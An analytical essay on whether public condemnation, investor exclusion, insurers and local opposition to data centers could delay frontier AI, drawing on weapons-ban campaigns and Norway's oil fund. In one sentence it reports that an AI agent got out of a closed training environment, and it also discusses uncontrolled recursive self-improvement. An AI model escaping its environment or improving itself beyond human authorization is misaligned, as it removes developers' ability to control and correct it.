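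An outsider would struggle to tell who is building superintelligence. A training run for it may look just like a run for next year's office assistant, and a developer can always name some task that its model still does badly. By the time a system indisputably met the definition, the prohibition would be too late. A developer that stopped would lose no current revenue, because no such product is on sale. But it would have to stop some way short of the goal, at a point nobody has agreed on, and give up the future profits that many investors have paid for.

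The word "superintelligence" is also losing its meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The White House has since held a "super intelligence" competition for children. Some agencies still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Campaigners often rename a practice to make people see it as wrong, but here a government has applied the name of what campaigners condemn to ordinary software.

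### AI that improves itself without human direction

Leaders at several companies already describe uncontrolled self-improvement as something to avoid, which gives campaigners a starting point. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The red lines call would prohibit systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization".

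All three phrases leave a lot of room for interpretation. AI already writes code, runs evaluations and helps train other models at the leading companies. In a discussion of the red lines call, one reader asked what would stop a company from having a person approve the AI's decisions without really checking them. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes strong recursion, in which AI progress breaks away from human control, from weak recursion, in which AI only speeds up research. Condemning only strong recursion requires companies to give up almost nothing until they are close to it, but condemning weak recursion would mean asking them to give up a tool that helps them keep up with competitors.

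Outsiders can't easily see either one. The work happens inside the company, may involve no product, and leaves nothing like the unexploded bomblets that researchers find after a cluster munition attack. Evidence would have to come from staff, auditors or the company's records. Stigma is therefore a weak tool here unless someone first gets access to that evidence.

### Models trained for biological design

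Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new molecules. They are AI's closest equivalent to cluster munitions because they are separate products with a describable purpose. Biden's order gave them their own threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models.

A large AI company could renounce the riskiest of these models without losing much revenue, since it earns most of its money elsewhere. But universities, nonprofit institutes and drug companies also make them, for good medical reasons. Outsiders can examine the published models and usually learn what data went into them, but a private laboratory could train one unnoticed because the training takes far fewer chips.

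A campaign would probably do better to condemn training on viruses that infect people than to condemn the whole field. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 model in 2025, and the model was still useful. But Evo 2 is free to download, so another group can train it further on the missing viruses. Even a successful campaign would not affect general models, which can also help with biology.

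### Release without safeguards

Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is the easiest of these targets to check, because anyone can question a public model and see what it will help with. Some developers have also set a standard by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a biological weapon. In one test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, to measure how much better they do with it. A company that released a model without enough safeguards after a bad result would be publicly breaking its own rule.

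For a company that runs its models on its own computers, compliance means some expense, some delay and some annoyed customers. The burden is much greater for a company that lets people download its models, because users can remove the safeguards, and it might have to stop releasing its best models for download.

Condemnation has the best chance of working here, but it would do the least to delay the capability itself. A developer could still keep the model inside the company, use it for AI research, and train a stronger one.

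### What may make AI easier to restrain

Mines were cheap and simple enough for more than 50 countries to make. By contrast, the main American AI companies are so few that their heads could meet around one table at the White House in September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord. This makes it easier for campaigners to follow each company closely and for the companies to watch each other. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but it mostly leaves the companies to police themselves, and no Chinese developer signed it.

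AI also differs from these weapons in its dependence on chips. While a workshop can make a crude mine, training a leading model takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so governments and suppliers could hold developers back by restricting the supply. Shame is less likely to move the suppliers, since selling chips for AI is Nvidia's main business rather than a sideline. The dependence may also weaken as companies learn to get the same capability from less computation. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

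The weapons campaigns recruited retired generals, but hardly anyone who was still making the weapons. AI campaigners have found support inside the AI companies. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the superintelligence statement. An OpenAI cofounder, Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed the red lines call. Signing is a much smaller step than resigning, but these people are hard to replace, and some of them have access to information that outsiders don't.

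Frontier AI's most unusual feature may be that its own developers warn about it. Alliant Techsystems insisted in 1997 that its mines were not the ones hurting civilians. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning alone doesn't prove much. But Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Landmine campaigners worked for years to make governments defend a weapon whose danger they had ignored, whereas several AI developers have already conceded the danger.

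A company can also use that concession to justify continuing, by arguing that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent got out of a closed training environment. That pause was caused by an accident, not stigma. Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind. If the companies agreed on such a limit, a developer that broke it would be much easier to shame than one that is simply building powerful AI, as all its rivals are.

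## Could investors cut off money to frontier AI developers?

Ethical investors acting alone probably could not cut off money to frontier AI developers, and selling the shares they already own would cost the developers very little. The developers do need more outside money than any weapons maker ever did. Even Meta and Alphabet, Google's owner, now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, but so far they have found plenty of buyers for their shares and bonds. Norway's state pension fund, the best-known ethical investor, stopped excluding companies in November 2025, largely because its rules might have forced it to sell its shares in some of the biggest technology companies.

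### Who pays for frontier AI

For years the large technology companies could build data centers with their profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. Free cash flow, which is the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on property and equipment, shows whether they still can. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter, at minus $5.9 billion, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

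Developers now draw on many kinds of money:

| Source of money | Recent example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion |
| Bonds | Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $28.7 billion |
| New shares in a listed company | Alphabet, June 2026 | $84.8 billion |
| First sale of shares to the public | Anthropic, November 2026 | About $81 billion |
| Suppliers and corporate partners | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in OpenAI, February 2026 | $110 billion |
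| Sovereign funds and private investors | GIC, MGX, Coatue and others in Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion |
| Leased data centers | Meta and Blue Owl, October 2025 | $27 billion |

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from new bonds and shares in the third quarter, more than four times its free cash flow shortfall. Part of the shortfall may be temporary. Items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and unsold inventory absorbed $17.4 billion during the quarter, and without them free cash flow would have been positive. Free cash flow over the previous twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but 73 percent lower than a year before.

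If nobody had bought Alphabet's new shares and bonds that quarter, and it had not drawn on its savings, it would have had to cut its spending on property and equipment by 18 percent, to $42.3 billion (ignoring dividends). That would still have been 77 percent more than it spent a year earlier.

The dependence is growing, though. Gerut reports that Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its operations brought in $127 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $170 billion a year at the same rate. Without growth in that figure, Alphabet would need about $130 billion from outside investors or its savings in 2027. The figure will probably grow, but the plan relies on investors in a way Google's earlier expansion did not.

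*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter. Its share price fell 7 percent after the results. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, and it is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening founder Mark Zuckerberg's control. Phillips concludes that the AI boom depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets".

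Some of the borrowing happens outside the developers' own accounts. In October 2025 Meta put a large data center in Louisiana into a joint venture that is 80 percent owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture raised most of the money by selling bonds, and Meta rents the data center. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, according to The Next Web. A company has to keep paying for a lease it has signed even if investors refuse to fund it, so a refusal would mainly affect projects that have not started.

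OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money the most because they have no search engine or social network to fund them. But many of their backers would be hard to shame. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI, and Nvidia's chips run OpenAI's models, so both companies get some of their investment back as revenue. Other investors have ties to governments. Singapore's government owns GIC, Abu Dhabi's backs MGX, and Qatar's sovereign fund joined an earlier Anthropic round in September 2025. These governments want a place in the AI industry, and a campaign in Europe or the United States would have about as little influence over them as PAX had over Norinco's Chinese lenders.

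Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record according to the Associated Press, brought in investors who are easier for campaigners to reach, including pension funds with members who can complain. It also gave the public a stake in the company. Because Anthropic does almost nothing except frontier AI, it can't satisfy investors who object by dropping a sideline, as Singapore Technologies Engineering did with cluster munitions.

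### How index funds come to own the developers

Index funds usually hold each company in their index in proportion to its stock market value, so their managers don't decide whether each company deserves the money. If Alphabet makes up 5 percent of the index, a fund with $1 billion holds $50 million of Alphabet.

Index funds also have to buy new shares. When a company issues them, the index provider raises the company's weight, and the funds that copy the index have to buy more. If index funds own a fifth of a company, they will end up with roughly a fifth of any large new issue. Index funds therefore help pay for data centers, even though no one decided that they should.

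Index providers add a newly listed company once it meets their rules, and some admit large newcomers much sooner than others. Most big indexes weight a company by only the shares the public can trade. Anthropic sold about 5 percent of the company, so its weight will start small and rise as employees and early investors become free to sell.

An investor who wants to exclude these companies has to use a special index or pick shares itself, and its returns will then differ considerably from the market's. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that the six largest shareholdings of Norway's fund in mid-2025 were all technology companies and made up about 10 percent of its value. If those companies outperformed the rest of the fund by 10 percentage points in a year, excluding them would lower the fund's return by about one point, or $21 billion for a fund of $2.1 trillion.

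The fund would gain as much in a year when the excluded companies did 10 points worse, so exclusion need not cost anything on average. But a fund manager or finance minister has to defend the bad years in public, and 2025 would have been one. Alphabet's share price had risen 51 percent by early November, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*.

### What exclusion would cost the developers

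Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investing at its present scale in the United States raises the targeted companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. That would add about $35 million a year to the cost of financing $800 billion, a round figure for a year's spending on AI infrastructure. Alphabet alone spent about $35 million on property and equipment every hour and a half in the third quarter.

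Their figure covers a broad set of companies that fail an ethical screen, so AI needs its own estimate. Assume that investors target the companies that build frontier AI and those that mainly finance it, and that these make up 20 percent of the stock market (V_D). That is a guess, but a reasonable one. The Norwegian fund keeps about 70 percent of its money in shares, so 10 percent of its total value is about 14 percent of its shares, and the American market is more concentrated than the world market. Assume also a market risk premium of 6 percent and a correlation of 0.8 between these companies and the rest, the lower of the two values that Berk and van Binsbergen used. Their formula then gives

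rise in cost of capital ≈ 0.06 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.8²) × γ/(1 − γ) = 43 basis points × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is again the excluders' share of all investors' wealth.

| Share of wealth that excludes | Rise in basis points | Yearly cost on $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | About $70 million |
| 10% | 4.8 | $380 million |
| 25% | 14 | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 43 | $3.5 billion |
| 80% | 173 | $14 billion |
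| 90% | 389 | $31 billion |

If investors with a quarter of all wealth refused to own frontier AI developers, a project would have to earn 10.14 percent instead of 10 percent to be worth building. Few boards can forecast the return on a data center that precisely. The required return would rise enough to make companies cancel many projects only if most of the world's investors took part.

This form of the formula also doesn't account for AI shares being more volatile than the market as a whole. If they are one and a half times as volatile, every figure in the table should be multiplied by the square of that ratio, 2.25. Exclusion by a quarter of investors would then cost about $2.6 billion a year, which is still about a third of one percent of the spending.

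The tradeoff is particularly poor for a single fund. If Norway's fund alone sold (a γ of about 1.3 percent), the formula implies that this would cost the developers about $46 million a year. In return, the fund's portfolio could easily fall $21 billion behind the market in a year.

All of this concerns shares that investors already own. Refusing to buy new shares and bonds could matter more, as the banks' refusal to lend did in coal. But the coal companies that suffered most were small and specialized, whereas Alphabet sells bonds to a great many funds and could pay for most of its construction itself. A refusal to lend would probably do more harm to the smaller firms that build data centers for others, many of which borrow against a handful of contracts. It would probably also do more harm to OpenAI and Anthropic if they came to need a lot of debt, and in that case Google and Meta would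 gain on two of their main rivals.

A belief that AI will be unprofitable could do more than exclusion to cut off the money. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost more than $500 billion in market value on 29 October 2026, after weak advertising revenue and heavy spending on AI. The share prices of companies excluded by Norway's fund fell far less and soon recovered. Campaigners might therefore do better to argue that dangerous capabilities will lead to lawsuits, accidents and bans that cost shareholders money. That argument can appeal to investors who don't care about ethics, but it would stop being convincing if AI developers made profits anyway, as Monsanto did.

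### Norway's fund stops excluding companies

Under the rules that Norway suspended in 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should exclude, and Norges Bank, the central bank, decided. The bank excluded 88 companies on this advice from 2015 to 2025, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, and another 65 for coal, which didn't require the council's advice. GlobalCapital says hundreds of other investors use the fund's guidelines and the council's work as a guide, so a change in Norway affects them too.

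A dispute unrelated to dangerous AI capabilities ended this system. In August 2025 the fund sold its $2.4 billion of shares in Caterpillar because Israeli forces had used the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and a Republican senator suggested tariffs on Norway.

The same reasoning could have led to much larger sales. The council had said it was investigating several technology companies over human rights and war, and a UN investigator had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on the occupied Palestinian territories. The fund had $103 billion invested in these three companies in mid-2025. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg argued in an October speech that a fund barred from the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund", according to IPE. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech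 Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that Stoltenberg later said the Caterpillar decision had risked becoming a "template". It puts the value of the technology holdings at risk at up to $230 billion.

Parliament backed a change on 4 November 2025 by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Three days later the government replaced the guidelines with temporary ones and appointed a committee to review the whole framework. The council may no longer recommend excluding a company, and Norges Bank may not decide to exclude one, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The council still investigates companies, but it no longer publishes its findings. It only passes them to the bank, which can talk to the company,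 vote its shares, or sell them under its ordinary investment mandate. The fund therefore no longer publicly accuses companies or excludes them, and in its past cases the accusation seems to have hurt companies more than the sale did.

Exclusions made before the suspension remain in force unless the bank lifts them. The council should still identify companies that make antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions, but for now it could not get any newly identified company excluded.

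Even the old rules would have been hard to use against a frontier AI developer. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the earlier criteria, and the only products they name are certain weapons, tobacco, recreational cannabis and coal. Exclusions for products had followed almost automatically, but exclusions for conduct required a judgment about how serious the violation was and how closely the company was involved. A developer could only come under the conduct criteria, perhaps the last one, which covers "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". That criterion covers risks as well as past harm. But if a model might someday help a stranger make a biological weapon, the violation has not happened yet, and the company would not be committing it.

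The council faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which contain hundreds of specially made components. It decided that excluding the maker of every component would be too sweeping and very difficult in practice. The supply chain of a frontier model includes chips, data centers, electricity and cloud services, and most of these suppliers have many other customers.

No permanent rules have followed yet. The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on 15 October 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). It would bring exclusion back, but Norges Bank should normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an account from NHH, the university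 where one of the members teaches. The council would assess companies but not recommend what to do about them. The committee would also let the fund own some companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies.

Two other proposals matter more for AI. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because wide exclusions might limit the fund's choices and weaken its long-term return. Schjerva (2026) calls this "too big to exclude" in the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"). Under the proposal, Norges Bank would consider whether the fund would remain broad and global after an exclusion, but Schjerva points out that the committee named no size at which this should start to count. The bank would also weigh how strongly the company's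 home country might retaliate. Both considerations would favor the large American developers.

Schjerva also reports that selling a generic product would not normally be a reason for exclusion, even if the customer used it for gross violations. A general-purpose AI model seems to fit that description. If the government adopts the proposal, a campaign would have to show that the developer itself had done something wrong, for example by knowingly releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

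Parliament may still change the plan. Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that parties whose votes the Labour government needs for its budget reacted angrily, mostly to the part about nuclear weapons. A public consultation will precede the government's proposal. The Norwegian trade union confederation LO (2026) expects the new framework to apply from 2027. In the week of the report, the anti-nuclear group ICAN Norge noted in its timeline, *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, that no company could be excluded on ethical grounds at that time.

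Norway could refuse to own cluster munition makers for years partly because they were a tiny part of the market. When its rules threatened about a tenth of the fund, a large majority of those voting chose to suspend the rules. The threat of American retaliation also contributed to the suspension. The Norwegian government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (March 2026) warns that other countries may see the fund as an arm of Norwegian foreign policy and react to it. A smaller pension fund would not attract as much attention, but it would affect the developers even less.

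### Votes, insurance and loan conditions

Investors who keep their shares can propose resolutions on AI, and several have won substantial support. In December 2023, a resolution asking Microsoft to report on the risk that its AI would spread misinformation won about 21 percent of the vote. In 2024, the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. Its resolutions won about 37 percent of the vote at Apple, with the support of Norway's fund, and about 43 percent at Netflix.

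In these proposals, shareholders asked for information, not for a company to stop developing a capability, and neither Apple nor Netflix was a frontier AI developer. Support can be much lower for proposals that go further. At Amazon in 2019, far fewer shareholders voted to restrict sales of facial recognition than to study it.

At two of the leading developers, outside shareholders can't win any vote that the founders oppose. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority at Alphabet, because their shares carry extra votes. Berk and van Binsbergen's advice to buy shares and vote doesn't work there. Norway's committee wants the fund to rely first on this kind of influence, but at Meta and Alphabet the fund could only use persuasion. A large minority vote might still embarrass the founders, especially if it included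 most of the other shareholders.

Insurers have a more direct reason to be careful, since they pay when something goes wrong. By November 2025, the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Insurers can usually absorb one large claim, but they worry more that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. They also have little past data for setting prices.

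That is caution about losses and has little to do with stigma. It could still put some pressure on developers, because business customers may hesitate to use a model if their own insurance won't cover its mistakes. But this would affect products in everyday use more than research inside the company. A rich developer can also set money aside for claims, and no ordinary policy would cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

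Lenders could ask for safety measures in their contracts, just as they already limit further borrowing. For example, they might require outside testing of new models, or the right to demand early repayment after a serious accident. Investors who bought bonds for Meta's Louisiana data center had little reason to ask for such terms, because they rely on Meta to keep paying, whatever its models can do. A lender to a company whose only business is AI has more at stake, since one disaster could destroy the borrower. Developers would also find such terms easier to accept than a demand to stop building frontier models, though they could avoid the terms by borrowing from a lender who didn't ask for them.

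## Has public condemnation slowed AI development so far?

Public condemnation has not yet measurably delayed any dangerous AI capability. Americans have become more worried about AI, some researchers have publicly quit, and local opposition has stopped data centers worth tens of billions of dollars. But opponents of data centers mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and AI companies' spending has kept growing quickly.

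### Miller's argument for a backlash

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller entered an essay in a contest on whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by 2043. He argued that the field would run short of money and talent if enough people came to see AI as evil, because people tend to shun whatever they consider evil and anyone connected to it. Forecasters usually ask how hard the technical problems are and assume that money and talent will keep arriving, an assumption Miller considered unsafe.

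Miller expected much of the anger to be about lost jobs, sexual uses such as fake pornography, and violence by people who hijack AI systems. Job losses seemed particularly likely to provoke anger because they would affect lawyers, programmers and other professionals with the education and savings to organize.

Miller argued that if AI were stigmatized, staff might be the first to leave. AI researchers are used to admiration, unlike scientists in long-controversial fields, and could easily find other well-paid computing work. Investors would start to treat AI like tobacco, and suppliers, from cloud companies to law firms, would not want to be associated with it. Politicians would find it easier to restrict AI, and officials would be more willing to enforce the restrictions. Miller later added that strict rules on AI would be unenforceable without stigma, because police and regulators won't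 use force to uphold a rule they don't believe in.

### Objections from readers

One critic argued that AI is too broad a category to condemn. If a company sells an app for making fake pornography, people will blame that company, and other developers can join in the criticism. This pattern held for police facial recognition, a disputed use that Amazon and Microsoft gave up while they continued to sell other AI.

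Another reader pointed out that the internet also spread a great deal of pornography but was too useful to ban. Miller answered that the benefits of today's narrow tools are much clearer than those of general AI, and that a campaign can change how people see the benefits. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI, though worried about jobs, and as wanting to slow development without stopping it.

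A third objection, about tactics, was that calling someone evil makes onlookers choose between the accuser and the accused. If 90 percent of them already agree with the accuser, the accused loses standing, but if only 1 percent do, the accuser looks like a crank. AI campaigners also rely on leading AI scientists, and even company heads, to persuade the public that the danger is real, so attacking these people would make the public less likely to believe their warnings. The critic advised campaigners at least to limit the blame to chief executives and leave ordinary researchers alone. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI but don't realize how many others do. That may be true, but someone can worry about AI without thinking it shameful to work at OpenAI.

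The most accurate prediction so far came from a reader who expected that any outrage would be about everyday problems with existing AI, and that the resulting restrictions would therefore do little about the most dangerous systems.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about the end of civilization to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. AI companies exaggerate a future harm and present themselves as the only ones able to control it, whereas the cigarette industry defended itself by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed it. Later that year, the president of the European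 Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules.

This sequence of events is suggestive, but the executives may have believed what they said and still not wanted to fall behind. The public also hasn't become less interested in ordinary harms, as it should have if fear of extinction had crowded out other concerns. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist quoted in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. Kayser-Bril's argument does identify a problem for campaigners, because an investor may take a warning that a product could end the world as evidence of how powerful the product is.

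### The harm from slowing down

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could have prevented some deaths. A rough calculation shows what this disagreement turns on. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year delay in AI meant that medicine failed to prevent 1 percent of those deaths, it would cost 600,000 lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by

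600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075, or 0.0075 percentage points

That is about one chance in 13,000. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several percent, and thinks an extra year of safety research would reduce it even slightly, should accept the delay. Andreessen dismisses the risk, and if he is right, the delay has no benefit to outweigh the deaths. The calculation also assumes that condemnation delays the whole field. If condemnation only moves the work to a less careful company, the risk could increase.

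### From a change in attitude to a delay

Condemnation slows AI only if it makes a company lose something, such as staff or a building site, and that loss delays a capability. There is much less evidence of such losses than of condemnation, and much less again that they have delayed a capability.

| Channel | Change in attitude | Cost to companies | Delay in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Large, especially among liberals | None directly | None known |
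| Staff | A few public resignations | Some experienced people lost | None known |
| Sites and power | Strong local opposition | Many projects stopped or delayed | Possible, probably small |
| Customers | A boycott of ChatGPT | Some users moved to a rival | None known |
| Law | Support for safety rules and local bans | Paused permits, paperwork | None known |

In late September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The polling center AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought development was too fast. In the Quinnipiac University Poll that month, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent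 supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent more recently, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, at 45 and then 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. If opposition to AI becomes part of one party's identity, the other party may start to defend the industry.

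These answers measure worry, and people can worry about a product they use every day. Campaigning also isn't the only cause of the change, since people have seen AI affect jobs, electricity bills and the news.

### Resignations

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

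These departures don't clearly show that stigma affects staff, because a researcher who leaves over what they have seen inside the company is acting on their own judgment rather than responding to public shame. Their departure may add to the stigma without resulting from it. There is also no public evidence that frontier developers now take longer to fill jobs.

Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. High pay could also be a sign of stigma, but these offers came before the autumn resignations, and the obvious reason for them was that several rich companies wanted the same few people.

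Bengio's appeal will probably most influence staff who already care about safety. If they leave and the colleagues who make models more capable stay, the company may become less careful but work just as fast. The company might slow down somewhat if it needs safety researchers to make its models reliable enough to sell. Robinson's job was to report on safety, so his departure probably didn't delay any training.

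Departures have also spread AI development to new companies. Former OpenAI employees who disagreed with its approach to safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Staff may also lose some of their influence as AI takes over more of the programming and research, because companies will need fewer people willing to do that work.

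Miller may have been partly right in a less visible way. One reader of the essay suspected that many talented people had already avoided work on more capable AI because they thought it could cause extinction. Nobody has counted them, and some people with the same fear joined AI companies to make the technology safer.

### Opposition to data centers

Local opposition has hindered AI companies more than any other form of public hostility. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that it blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects in three months, about as many as in all of 2025. In the second quarter, it disrupted more than half of the large developments that the group began tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) describes third-quarter figures from Relae,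 a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct.

| Quarter of 2026 | Source of the count | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the third row doesn't show that opposition has weakened. Relae counted 16 projects stopped by opposition, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026), which uses its own data, also found a record number of cancellations in the first quarter.

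The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first months of the year, according to Fortune (2026). By the second quarter they were in every state except Hawaii. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against one project in Tennessee. Some places have acted before receiving a specific proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

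On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to adopt a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. In May, requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data center power were waiting in the state's grid queue.

Hochul's reasons for the moratorium had little to do with dangerous AI. She said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise (King 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Her office promised in a press release that towns will be able to get millions of dollars from new development (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). A government that considered data centers shameful would be unlikely to negotiate a share of the proceeds.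 A company can answer Hochul's objections by paying for its own power lines and using less water, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks AI could kill everyone.

The two kinds of opposition overlap. In October, protesters in New York demonstrated against both artificial intelligence and data centers. Dislike of AI may also make residents less willing to tolerate noise they would have accepted from a factory. In one survey, 59 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Researchers could separate the motives by comparing opposition to data centers with opposition to other buildings that use as much power and water.

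### How much delay could lost sites cause?

The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 might be late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. The causes included power shortages and slow permits as well as community opposition, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on how much capacity opposition might delay.

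Suppose a company plans to double its computing capacity in a year, from 1 unit to 2, but a share *s* of the new capacity isn't ready at the end of the year. It then has 2 − *s* units. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 2 units late by

delay in years = log₂(2 / (2 − s))

With *s* at 0.3, the delay is about three months, and at 0.5 it is five months. If local opposition caused a fifth of the shortfall, which is only a guess, it would delay the company by two to four weeks. The delay in capabilities would probably be shorter, because a company short of chips can prioritize training its next model and limit what customers use. Better training methods would also make up for some of the missing capacity.

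Developers may also move a stopped project somewhere else. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. The quarterly totals don't show how many developers found another site. Moving becomes harder as more places refuse data centers, and campaigns against them have spread to Europe, Australia and South Africa.

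### A boycott that helped a competitor

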